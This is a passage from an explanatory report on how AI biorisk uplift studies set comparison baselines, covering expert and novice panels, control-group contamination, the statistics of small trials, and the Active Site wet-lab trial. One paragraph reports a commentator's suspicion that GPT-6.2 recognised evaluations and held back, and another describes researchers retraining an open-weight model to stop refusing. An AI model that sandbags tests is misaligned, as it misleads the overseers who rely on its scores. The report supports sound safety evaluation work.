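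Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out an industry consensus threshold for models that significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". This wording doesn't specify the date of those resources, so two companies could both accept it and use baselines several years apart.

Even OpenAI's wording is inconsistent about the baseline. The lowest biological tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a year. A model that helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did, but only slightly more than a current search engine with AI answers, would fit the descriptions of both the lowest and middle tiers. A cautious reader would apply the middle tier, but the text doesn't specify this.

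Researchers can't exactly recreate a baseline set in the past. They can block AI services and switch off AI search features, but they can't remove AI-written pages from the web or make participants forget what they have learned from chatbots. OpenAI's baseline also assumes "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. A control group with a few hours and a free search engine has less than that, so the trial may overstate uplift relative to the threshold.

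The comparison date may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework OpenAI is rewriting dates from 2023. If the new version moved the comparison from 2021 to 2025, a model that now counts as High could fall below the threshold.

### How small steps add up

The "boiling frog" problem gets worse when gains compound. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, and each of five successive AI releases multiplies the previous success rate by 1.3.

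| Release | Success rate | Ratio to predecessor | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 17% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 22% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 29% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 37% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The total increase is a factor of $1.3^5 \approx 3.7$. A developer that held a special review only when a model raised success by at least 50% over the previous model would never hold one.

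Small trials make this harder to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 10% to 13%, researchers would need nearly 1,800 people in each group. They would need about 470 for the last and largest step, but only about 40 for the whole rise from 10% to 37%. A trial with 55 people in each group, the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed, would probably miss any single step but would very likely detect the whole rise.

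Researchers can also multiply the ratios from successive trials. Suppose each of the five trials estimates a ratio of 1.3, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.7, so each result is consistent with no change. If the trials' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the product runs from about 2.1 to 6.7, which excludes no change. This works only if every trial has a control group that uses the previous model, and if the tasks and participants stay similar.

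Keeping comparison groups similar over time is difficult. One interviewee said that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI. Another pointed out that researchers can't rerun an uplift study on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit a new group. A baseline also becomes less realistic as it ages, so researchers can use it to measure how far capability has risen but not what a new release adds today.

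### How OpenAI compared its open-weight models

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models before the company released them. Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, the researchers trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

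They then used two kinds of AI baseline. The first consisted of the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Comparing gpt-oss with these models showed what it would add to AI that anyone could already download. The second was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without the usual refusals.

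In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on one test of tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in protocols. Both it and the version without extra training were significantly better than all three rivals on a new set of troubleshooting questions. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's external tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

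Wallace and colleagues concluded from the open-weight comparison that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, which is a claim about marginal risk. The o3 comparison supported a claim closer to absolute risk. If o3 is below High, and gpt-oss is generally no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is probably below High too. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

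The choice of o3 mattered to that argument. Showing that gpt-oss was weaker than ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI already treated as High in biology, would have proved little, because gpt-oss could still have been above the High threshold. But the argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and SecureBio's results leave little margin for error in that judgement.

The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training that they did not give the open-weight models they compared it with. Those models' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them, and gpt-oss looks like a larger advance than it was. This strengthens the conclusion that the marginal risk was small, but it isn't reassuring about absolute risk, because stronger competing models would mean that more dangerous capability was already public.

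In cybersecurity, o3 was the only baseline. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, but on the hardest tests, which simulate whole networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Those zeros show that the models lacked skills needed for a complete attack, at least with the tools they had in mid-2025, but not which model was closer to succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. For example, once OpenAI released gpt-oss, the model in their study, it became one of the existing models against which the next developer could measure marginal risk.

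### Control-group contamination

Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without the AI use it anyway. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Someone in an internet-only group, like the one in the Active Site trial, may be able to open a chatbot in seconds. AI use is contamination only if the study's rules forbid it, and in a trial of marginal risk, the control group may be meant to have a chatbot.

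Spillover is indirect use of the AI, in which treated participants pass answers or methods they got from it to the comparison group. It is most likely among people who share a classroom or laboratory.

Both usually make uplift look smaller than it is. Let $c$ be the share of the control group that secretly uses the AI, and suppose it helps them as much as it helps the treated group. Then

$$\text{measured uplift} = (1 - c) \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

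If the true success rates are 10% without the model and 25% with it, and a fifth of the control group cheats by using the model, the control group's success rate rises to 13%. The measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12, and the ratio of the two rates falls from 2.5 to 1.9. Researchers would also need about 1.7 times as many participants to detect the difference. This error favours release because it can make a harmful model appear safe.

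The bias can even reverse the apparent effect if some of the control group uses a better AI than the one in the trial. Suppose 40% of the control group uses a model that raises people's scores to 50%. The control group then averages 26%, and the tested model appears to lower performance slightly. If an AI actually does lower performance, ordinary contamination hides part of the drop.

Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies from their interviewees. Each leaves a gap, so researchers will probably need more than one.

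| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI sites on the network | Use of known AI services | AI features inside permitted sites, or a phone on mobile data |
| Supplying restricted laptops | Use of personal AI apps and accounts | Use of a second device |
| Separate rooms or staggered sessions | Sharing between the groups during the study | Contact outside the sessions |
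| Usage logs | Undetected use on supplied devices | Use on devices without logging |
| Amnesty after the study | Silence from people who fear a penalty | Silence from people who are embarrassed or distrust the offer |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants interact. If members of a laboratory are likely to help one another, researchers can assign each laboratory as a whole to one condition. This makes the results less precise, because ten laboratories of ten people give less independent information than a hundred separate individuals.

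Rewards for success may make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. Longer studies in ordinary workplaces are more realistic than a supervised afternoon, but offer more opportunities for contamination.

Removing cheaters from the control group can introduce a different bias. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in a control group would succeed unaided, and that the 20 keenest participants cheat, including 6 of those 10. Without the cheaters, the control group's success rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, instead of 10%. The treated group still includes its keenest members, so if 25% of that group succeed, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points instead of 15. If the weakest participants had cheated, removing them would have made the measured uplift too small.

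It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group, report that result first, and then adjust for the cheating. In the example where a fifth of the control group cheated, dividing the measured 12 points by 0.8, the share who followed the rules, gives the true 15. This calculation assumes that everyone in the treated group used the AI, that the cheaters used the same AI, and that it helped them as much as it helped others. It also requires a good estimate of how many people cheated, which is a strong reason to offer an amnesty. If only half of the cheaters admit it and the logs miss the rest, the adjusted figure is 13.3 points instead of 15.

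## Building an expert baseline

When a threat model requires a comparison with professionals, evaluators have to decide who qualifies. An expert is someone with professional training in the skill the task tests. For practical biology, whether someone qualifies depends on their field, their specialty within it, how many years of hands-on experience they have, and how recently they last did the work.

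Many studies rely on a doctorate in the wider field, probably because it is easy to check. It is a weak criterion because it shows that someone once completed original research on a narrow subject, which may have little to do with the task. The table shows four invented candidates for a test on diagnosing failed cell-culture experiments.

| Candidate | Doctorate in biology | Right specialty | Hands-on years | At the bench in the past two years |
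|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational virologist | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| Professor who now manages a large laboratory | Yes | Yes | 12 | No |
| Recent graduate from a neighbouring field | Yes | No | 5 | Yes |
| Senior technician | No | Yes | 15 | Yes |

A rule that experts must have a doctorate admits the first three and turns away the technician, who is probably the best qualified.

OpenAI set a stricter rule when it recruited scientists to write the 750 research tasks in LifeSciBench, requiring PhD-level training and direct experience of advancing drug-discovery programmes. However, these scientists can't also serve as the comparison group, because they already know the answers.

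Descriptions of experts vary a lot in detail, even within one organisation. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its own scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. SecureBio says they had doctorates and a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience, and it lists their specialties, from neurovirology to bacterial evolution. But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which summarises the next round of tests, says only that the people whose scores appear beside the model's were "PhD-level experts".

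Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on whether the experts are tested only in their own specialties. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from four specialties, and each expert correctly answers 40% of the questions in their own specialty and 15% of the rest. Each expert then averages about 21% on the whole test. A model that scores 30% in every specialty would outperform every expert on the whole test but do worse than the specialists in each specialty.

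### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) deals with this problem by matching experts to questions. SecureBio's test has 322 questions on practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Many include an image, such as a photograph of a result that looks wrong. The questions cover methods that could be used for both research and misuse, but leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

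For the baseline, 36 virologists each answered a set of questions from their own specialties. They could search the internet but could not use AI, and they averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, then the best model, scored about 44% in April 2025 and outscored 94% of the experts.

o3 outscored 94% of the 36 virologists, or 34 of them, so two did better than o3. It is hard to say whether those two were exceptional or lucky, because each expert answered only part of the test. An expert with a 22% chance of getting each question right will get at least five of ten questions right about one time in twenty. Among 36 equally able experts, one or two would do this by luck.

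By 2026, the GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested had scored 52.0%, beating every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model do this, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June, scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

Both models also beat the experts on three related tests, which cover general molecular biology, work with high-concern human pathogens, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In the GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio places the model above all the experts on the last of these, World Class Bio, but according to a chart caption, one expert who answered only two questions did better. Someone who gets half of such questions right has a one-in-four chance of a perfect score on two. Evaluators who report percentiles should therefore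 set a minimum number of questions per expert before they see the scores.

Readers also need to check which version of the test a score comes from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without images and gives an expert average of 21.1% for them. It counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images. This leaves 107 text-only questions, about a third of the 322 that SecureBio counts in the full test. The expert averages for the two versions are nearly the same, but a model that reads text better than images could score quite differently on them.

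### What a low expert average can mean

It seems odd that specialists with internet access should get only about a fifth of the questions right in their own specialties. Part of the explanation is the scoring. The VCT gives several statements per question and requires the test-taker to pick out every correct one, with no credit for a partly correct selection. If a question has five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting the whole question right is

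$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22$$

An expert who is right about three statements in four would therefore score 22%. Scoring 52% would require being right about 88% of them. These figures assume that mistakes on different statements are independent, which they probably aren't, but they show how this scoring turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores. The experts are much better at virology than a score of 22% suggests, and the model's lead is real but smaller than its score, more than twice theirs, suggests.

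A low expert average may also reflect problems with the test or the baseline. The answer key may be wrong, or may reflect one author's laboratory habits when other competent people would do something else. The questions may depend on details that only the author would know. The experts may have hurried. The creators may also have kept the questions that earlier specialists got wrong, which would partly explain the low average.

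When experts miss a question, their wrong answers can help evaluators tell whether the question is hard or the answer key is wrong. If ten specialists each choose a different wrong answer, the question is probably hard. If eight of the ten independently choose the same wrong answer, the key is worth rechecking. It also helps to show the experts the author's explanation afterwards and record how many accept it. Experts who then see their mistake have confirmed the question, while those who still disagree have probably found a fault in it.

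Faulty questions can distort the comparison in either direction. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons well will lose points, as the experts do. But a model that has learned the same textbook convention as the question's author may get credit on a question that practising virologists disagree about. OpenAI's best scores rose only about ten percentage points between April 2025 and June 2026, while its models improved much faster in many other fields. This may be because some of the questions the models still miss have no answer that most specialists would accept, but those questions may also be difficult or depend on images that models still interpret poorly.

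### Expert scores on other biology tests

Other biology tests have very different expert scores.

| Test | Expert score | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79.0% | Chooses the correction for a faulty laboratory protocol |
| WMDP-Biology | 60.5% | Chooses one of four answers to a question on knowledge linked to misuse |
| BioLP-bench | 38.4% | Finds a planted error in a protocol and describes it in writing |
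| Virology Capabilities Test | about 22% | Selects every correct statement about a laboratory problem |

The two tests with the highest expert scores are the only two on which test-takers pick one answer from a list, so guessing helps. On WMDP-Biology, someone who knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will score about 60%. The scores therefore don't show that virologists know less than the people who took ProtocolQA.

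ProtocolQA shows how much question format can affect an expert baseline. OpenAI rewrote its 108 multiple-choice questions as questions with short written answers, then tested 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, according to OpenAI's 2025 system cards, compared with an expert score of 79.0% on the original version. The two groups of experts were different people, so the format may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains most of it. A model that scores 60% would beat the typical expert on the written version but fall well short of the expert baseline on the multiple-choice version.

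The expert score also limits how far a model can outscore experts. A perfect model would beat them by 21 percentage points on ProtocolQA, or 1.3 times their score, and by 78 points on the VCT, or 4.5 times their score. Ranking dangers by how far models exceed experts would therefore put virology at the top partly because of how SecureBio wrote the VCT.

Comparisons across these tests also need to account for who took them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that model reports give at least the number of participants, their specific field, and their education or professional experience. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the 38.4% score came from people who write protocols for a living or from recent graduates who occasionally follow one.

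### Average, percentile, consensus or best attempt

Even with the right experts and sound questions, evaluators must choose how to turn a set of human scores into a single threshold for the model, and that choice can determine the evaluation's result.

If the experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, several common bars have the form

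$$\text{bar} = \mu + z\sigma$$

where $z$ depends on the bar. The table assumes that experts average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the model scores 57%.

| Bar | $z$ | Score needed | Model at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 0 | 50.0% | Passes |
| Expected best of two experts | 0.56 | 55.6% | Passes |
| 80th percentile of experts | 0.84 | 58.4% | Fails |
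| Expected best of ten experts | 1.54 | 65.4% | Fails |

A developer could truthfully announce that the same model "exceeds the expert baseline" or "remains below the expert baseline", depending on which baseline evaluators choose. Evaluators should therefore choose the baseline before they see the model's score.

The average expert score suits a threat model in which the AI replaces an ordinary professional an attacker might otherwise have to hire. The 80th percentile represents a strong professional. Low scores from a few participants who gave up early pull the average down but barely change the 80th percentile.

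The expected best score rises with the number of people tested. Under the same assumptions, it is about 62% for 5 experts and about 71% for 36. Beating all 36 virologists is therefore a stronger result than beating a panel of five, although both could be reported as "better than every expert tested". A developer could make this bar easier to clear by recruiting fewer experts.

"Best attempt" can also mean that a question counts as solved if anyone in the group solves it, which sets a far higher bar. If ten experts each had an independent 22% chance on every question, at least one would be right 92% of the time. But the group would seldom know which member was right, so this bar is fair only for tasks where people can tell whether an attempt worked, as they often can when running a program or opening a lock.

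Consensus is the answer a group settles on, either by voting or by talking it over. Its score depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes, so it can't be calculated from the average and spread of their individual scores. If three experts vote on questions with one tempting wrong answer, and each is right 60% of the time with independent errors, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Discussion can do better than voting on hard questions, because one person who knows the answer may persuade the others, but it can do worse if the most senior person is confident and wrong.

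### Expert reference scores in system cards

OpenAI has used several of these bars, sometimes for the same test. For the written version of ProtocolQA, its 2025 system cards reported both the 19 scientists' median score, 42%, and their consensus score, 54%. A model that scored 50% would have been above the median scientist but below the consensus. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and the consensus score was 80%. A model could outscore four in five experts on that test and still score 10 or more points below the consensus.

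OpenAI moved to a single bar for TroubleshootingBench, which consists of real errors in protocols that experts wrote from their own experience. Twelve people with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", meaning a score that suggests, but does not establish, that a model may have reached the company's High level. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, still listed both TroubleshootingBench and the written ProtocolQA among its biology tests.

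By the autumn, a threshold could appear in public without any description of an expert baseline. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes the card for GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer biology questions. On a test of biorisk knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, the indicative threshold for High is 80%. This matches the consensus score from the 2025 tacit-knowledge test and may come from it, but a reader who sees only "80%" can't tell whether it is one specialist's score, a panel's score or a round number.

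OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6 on that test by asking each question 32 times and taking the most frequent answer. The model got 78.3%, just under the threshold. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide knowledge the model has. That score was 85.0%, above the threshold. With this adjustment, the model passed the High thresholds on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating.

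Taking the most frequent of 32 answers is also a kind of consensus, so if the 80% does come from a panel of experts, the comparison is at least between two group answers. But 32 answers from one model are much less independent than answers from 32 people, so voting corrects the model's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones.

Experts took on other roles in the evaluation of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. For one of them, Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The correct answers come from laboratory results, so they don't depend on an author's opinion. But a human baseline would still be useful. If researchers in the same field predict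 the results as well as the model does, it adds little to their judgement, but if they do no better than chance, even a modest score from the model would be notable.

In another test, the research firm Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms and no human guidance once a run had started. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. An obvious candidate is the score of a trained scientist, or a small team, in the same simulation. Until somebody measures that score, readers can compare the result only with earlier models' results, which shows progress but not how close the model is to professional work.

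OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats. Their judgment is informative because people of that standing can recognise a worthless idea that a less qualified marker might accept. But it is the opinion of two people, and there is no score for what they or anyone else would have produced without the model. They also used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, so their verdict doesn't cover what a specialist could get from the same model with better questions.

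Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, while OpenAI's own tests for the High level showed slightly lower scores and SecureBio's results were mixed. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. A simpler possibility is that the tests measure different skills. Expert scores on each test would not settle which explanation is right, but they would show whether the disagreement matters. A small decline matters much more if it has just put the model below the specialists than if the model still scores far above all of them.

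### Small samples and scarce specialists

Expert groups are usually small, and the uncertainty in their scores is easy to overlook because model scores look precise. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. It ran the test at least ten times, and a margin that narrow can reflect only the variation between runs. The model's score could easily change by several points on a different set of 322 questions. The margin also doesn't measure the uncertainty in the scores of the experts, who can't take the test ten times.

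The next table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an expert average when individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Number of experts | Margin around the average |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±12 points |
| 12 | ±6 points |
| 36 | ±3 points |
| 100 | ±2 points |

If five experts average 50%, the true average for similar experts could plausibly be between 38% and 62%. A model that scores 57% might therefore be well above or somewhat below a typical expert.

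Estimating a high percentile takes more people than estimating an average. If scores are normally distributed, evaluators who read the 80th percentile directly off the data need about twice as many experts to estimate it as precisely as the mean. With 12 people, as in the TroubleshootingBench baseline, there is a 7% chance ($0.8^{12}$) that everyone in the group falls below the profession's true 80th percentile. The threshold would then be too low however the evaluators calculated it. This error is cautious, because models would reach the threshold early, but the threshold would be too high if the group happened to include several outstanding people.

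Adding experts quickly becomes expensive. If three specialists each spend 20 minutes on every question in a test the size of the VCT, the work takes 322 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $48,000, not counting the cost of writing or reviewing the questions. Writing questions also uses up the supply of specialists, and LifeSciBench alone took 173.

If only six people in a specialty have the kind of rare knowledge that World Class Bio tests, no budget will produce a sample of 36. Evaluators can test all six, report each score separately, and treat the six as the whole population instead of a sample. They can also widen the definition of an expert, as long as they disclose the change, because the wider group will probably score lower and make the model look better by comparison.

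Evaluators may also settle for a baseline on part of a test. SecureBio's ABLE tests how well an AI agent uses specialised biological software, and gives expert scores for three of its nine tasks. Evaluators can compare a model with experts on those three tasks, but only with other models on the remaining six. An average over all nine would hide which results can be compared with experts.

### When the real comparison is a team

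All of these baselines test people individually, but an expert group working on a novel threat would divide the work. In the earlier example with four specialties, each expert averaged 21% on the whole test, below the model's 30%. A team with one expert from each specialty could give each question to the member who specializes in it and score 40%, outperforming the model.

The VCT does roughly the same thing by matching questions to virologists' specialties. The virologists' average of 22% therefore approximates what a team of specialists would score if each question went to one suitable member and nobody discussed the answers. Models scored far higher, at 52% and 54%. Discussion would probably raise the human score, as it may have done for OpenAI's consensus groups, but nobody can work out by how much from individual answers.

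Answering troubleshooting questions is also only a small part of a team's work. Team members plan experiments together, notice one another's errors and decide when to abandon an approach. To compare a model with a team on this work, evaluators have to watch whole teams attempt a long project, and recruiting enough specialists becomes very difficult. A study with two groups of ten four-person teams would need 80 specialists and produce only 20 results. Even if one team in ten succeeded without the model and six in ten succeeded with it, the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance, with a p-value of about 0.06.

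## Building a novice baseline

A novice is a person without hands-on experience in the tested skill. Everyone has some experience, so each study has to decide which kinds rule someone out. The table compares the novices in two biology studies with the actors described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

| Study or threshold | Who counts | Education | Skill with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | People with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the laboratory techniques involved | Mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields | A four-hour course for everyone |
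| Scale AI and SecureBio study, written tests | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Mostly arts and social sciences | Some had tested AI models before |
| Scale AI and SecureBio study, coding tasks | The same, but able to program | Scientific and technical subjects | Some had tested AI models before |
| OpenAI, biological High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Some relevant training | Unspecified |
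| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | For example, a science degree | Unspecified |

Active Site screened people for laboratory experience but not for knowledge of biology. Its biology students roughly fit OpenAI's description of a novice. Few participants fit Anthropic's example, because only 22 of the 153 had a bachelor's or master's degree.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Scale AI and SecureBio study, relied on participants' descriptions of their own backgrounds. The ten people who took the written tests had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, so they were less like the actor either company describes. They probably knew less biology than Active Site's students, so they had more to gain from a good answer and were less able to recognise a bad one. But some participants in the study had experience of evaluating AI models or writing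 prompts for them. Neither company's wording addresses people who are novices in biology but fairly skilled with the tool.

### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers build novice baselines from volunteers who consent, complete safety training and have time to spare. They can't recruit people who want to build weapons, and it would be irresponsible to give such people laboratory practice. Active Site advertised around Boston for people who were free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks in the summer, a schedule that suits students better than people with jobs. The average participant was about 24.

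These volunteers may have been less determined than a real attacker. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and could leave without penalty. They showed some persistence, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average. But the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home or asking anyone for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks even if they were close to succeeding. Someone with a strong motive could work in the evenings, consult a former classmate and continue for a year.

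In other ways the volunteers had it easier than an attacker would. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not ask them to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, and might become careless or give up for fear of being caught.

More determination would probably raise success rates both with and without AI, so its effect on uplift is hard to predict. A persistent person might find the answer without AI, which would reduce uplift, or might keep questioning a model until it corrected its mistake, which would increase uplift. Active Site looked for such differences in a cell-growing task. In the group without AI, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no sign that the benefit of AI depended on people's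 reasoning or their experience with biology or AI, but with about 76 people in each group, it could have detected only large differences.

Skill with AI is easier to change than motivation, and it may matter more. METR (2026) notes that many trial participants may be slow to learn to use the model well. An attacker could have years of daily practice with chatbots, or use tools that others build on top of a model months after its release. Evaluators therefore need to report how well the participants in a novice baseline could use AI, just as they report the experts' specialties in an expert baseline.

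### The Active Site trial

The 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before the assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups.

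The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. The table gives the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the full paper.

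| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

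Ability was also unevenly spread among the volunteers. In the internet-only group of 76 people, 14 assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. Five of those nine completed all three core tasks, including DNA assembly. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, only one or two of the nine would be expected to have assembled the DNA. Because a few capable people did well at all the tasks, multiplying average pass rates would have greatly underestimated how many would finish. For a threat model, those few may matter more than the typical volunteer.

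The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it would have been nearly twice as large if the researchers had tested for harm as well as improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, with a p-value of 0.025. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran several such tests without adjusting for their number, and dropping people who left can disturb the balance that random assignment creates. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

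*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* divides the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. But they suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further into them, even when they didn't finish.

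### The pooled estimate and the trial's low power

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model includes a general skill level for each participant and treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical. Results from the easier tasks, where many people succeeded, help estimate AI's effect on the harder ones.

The statistical model estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was below 1. The estimate is above 1 only because the statistical model also uses the results from other tasks. That is reasonable if AI that helps people grow cells also tends to help them assemble DNA, but in the raw data, success was higher with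 AI on one of those two tasks and lower on the other. The researchers also designed this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low.

The estimate is most useful for ruling out a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. An uplift of that size is well outside the interval, although a doubling is inside it.

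The trial was too small to reliably detect a near-doubling of the success rate because the researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, that would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded. At that rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

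The shortfall came from two of the tasks. Pilot work had suggested that 53% would grow the cells without AI, close to the actual 55%. The researchers also expected 58.5% to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. A larger pilot study might have revealed this in time to make those tasks easier or the trial longer.

Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people who predicted the main outcome before the results were known. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions.

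| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to begin. But their two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is almost the same as the pooled estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have judged AI's contribution fairly well, even though they badly misjudged the novice baseline.

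After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 9 raised it, and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed.

METR considers the novice baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, readers can compare it with a measured starting rate of about 7% instead of a guess. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

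### How the participants used AI

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the result isn't due to people ignoring the models. Use varied widely, however. Some participants generated almost no text with AI, while one generated 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment.

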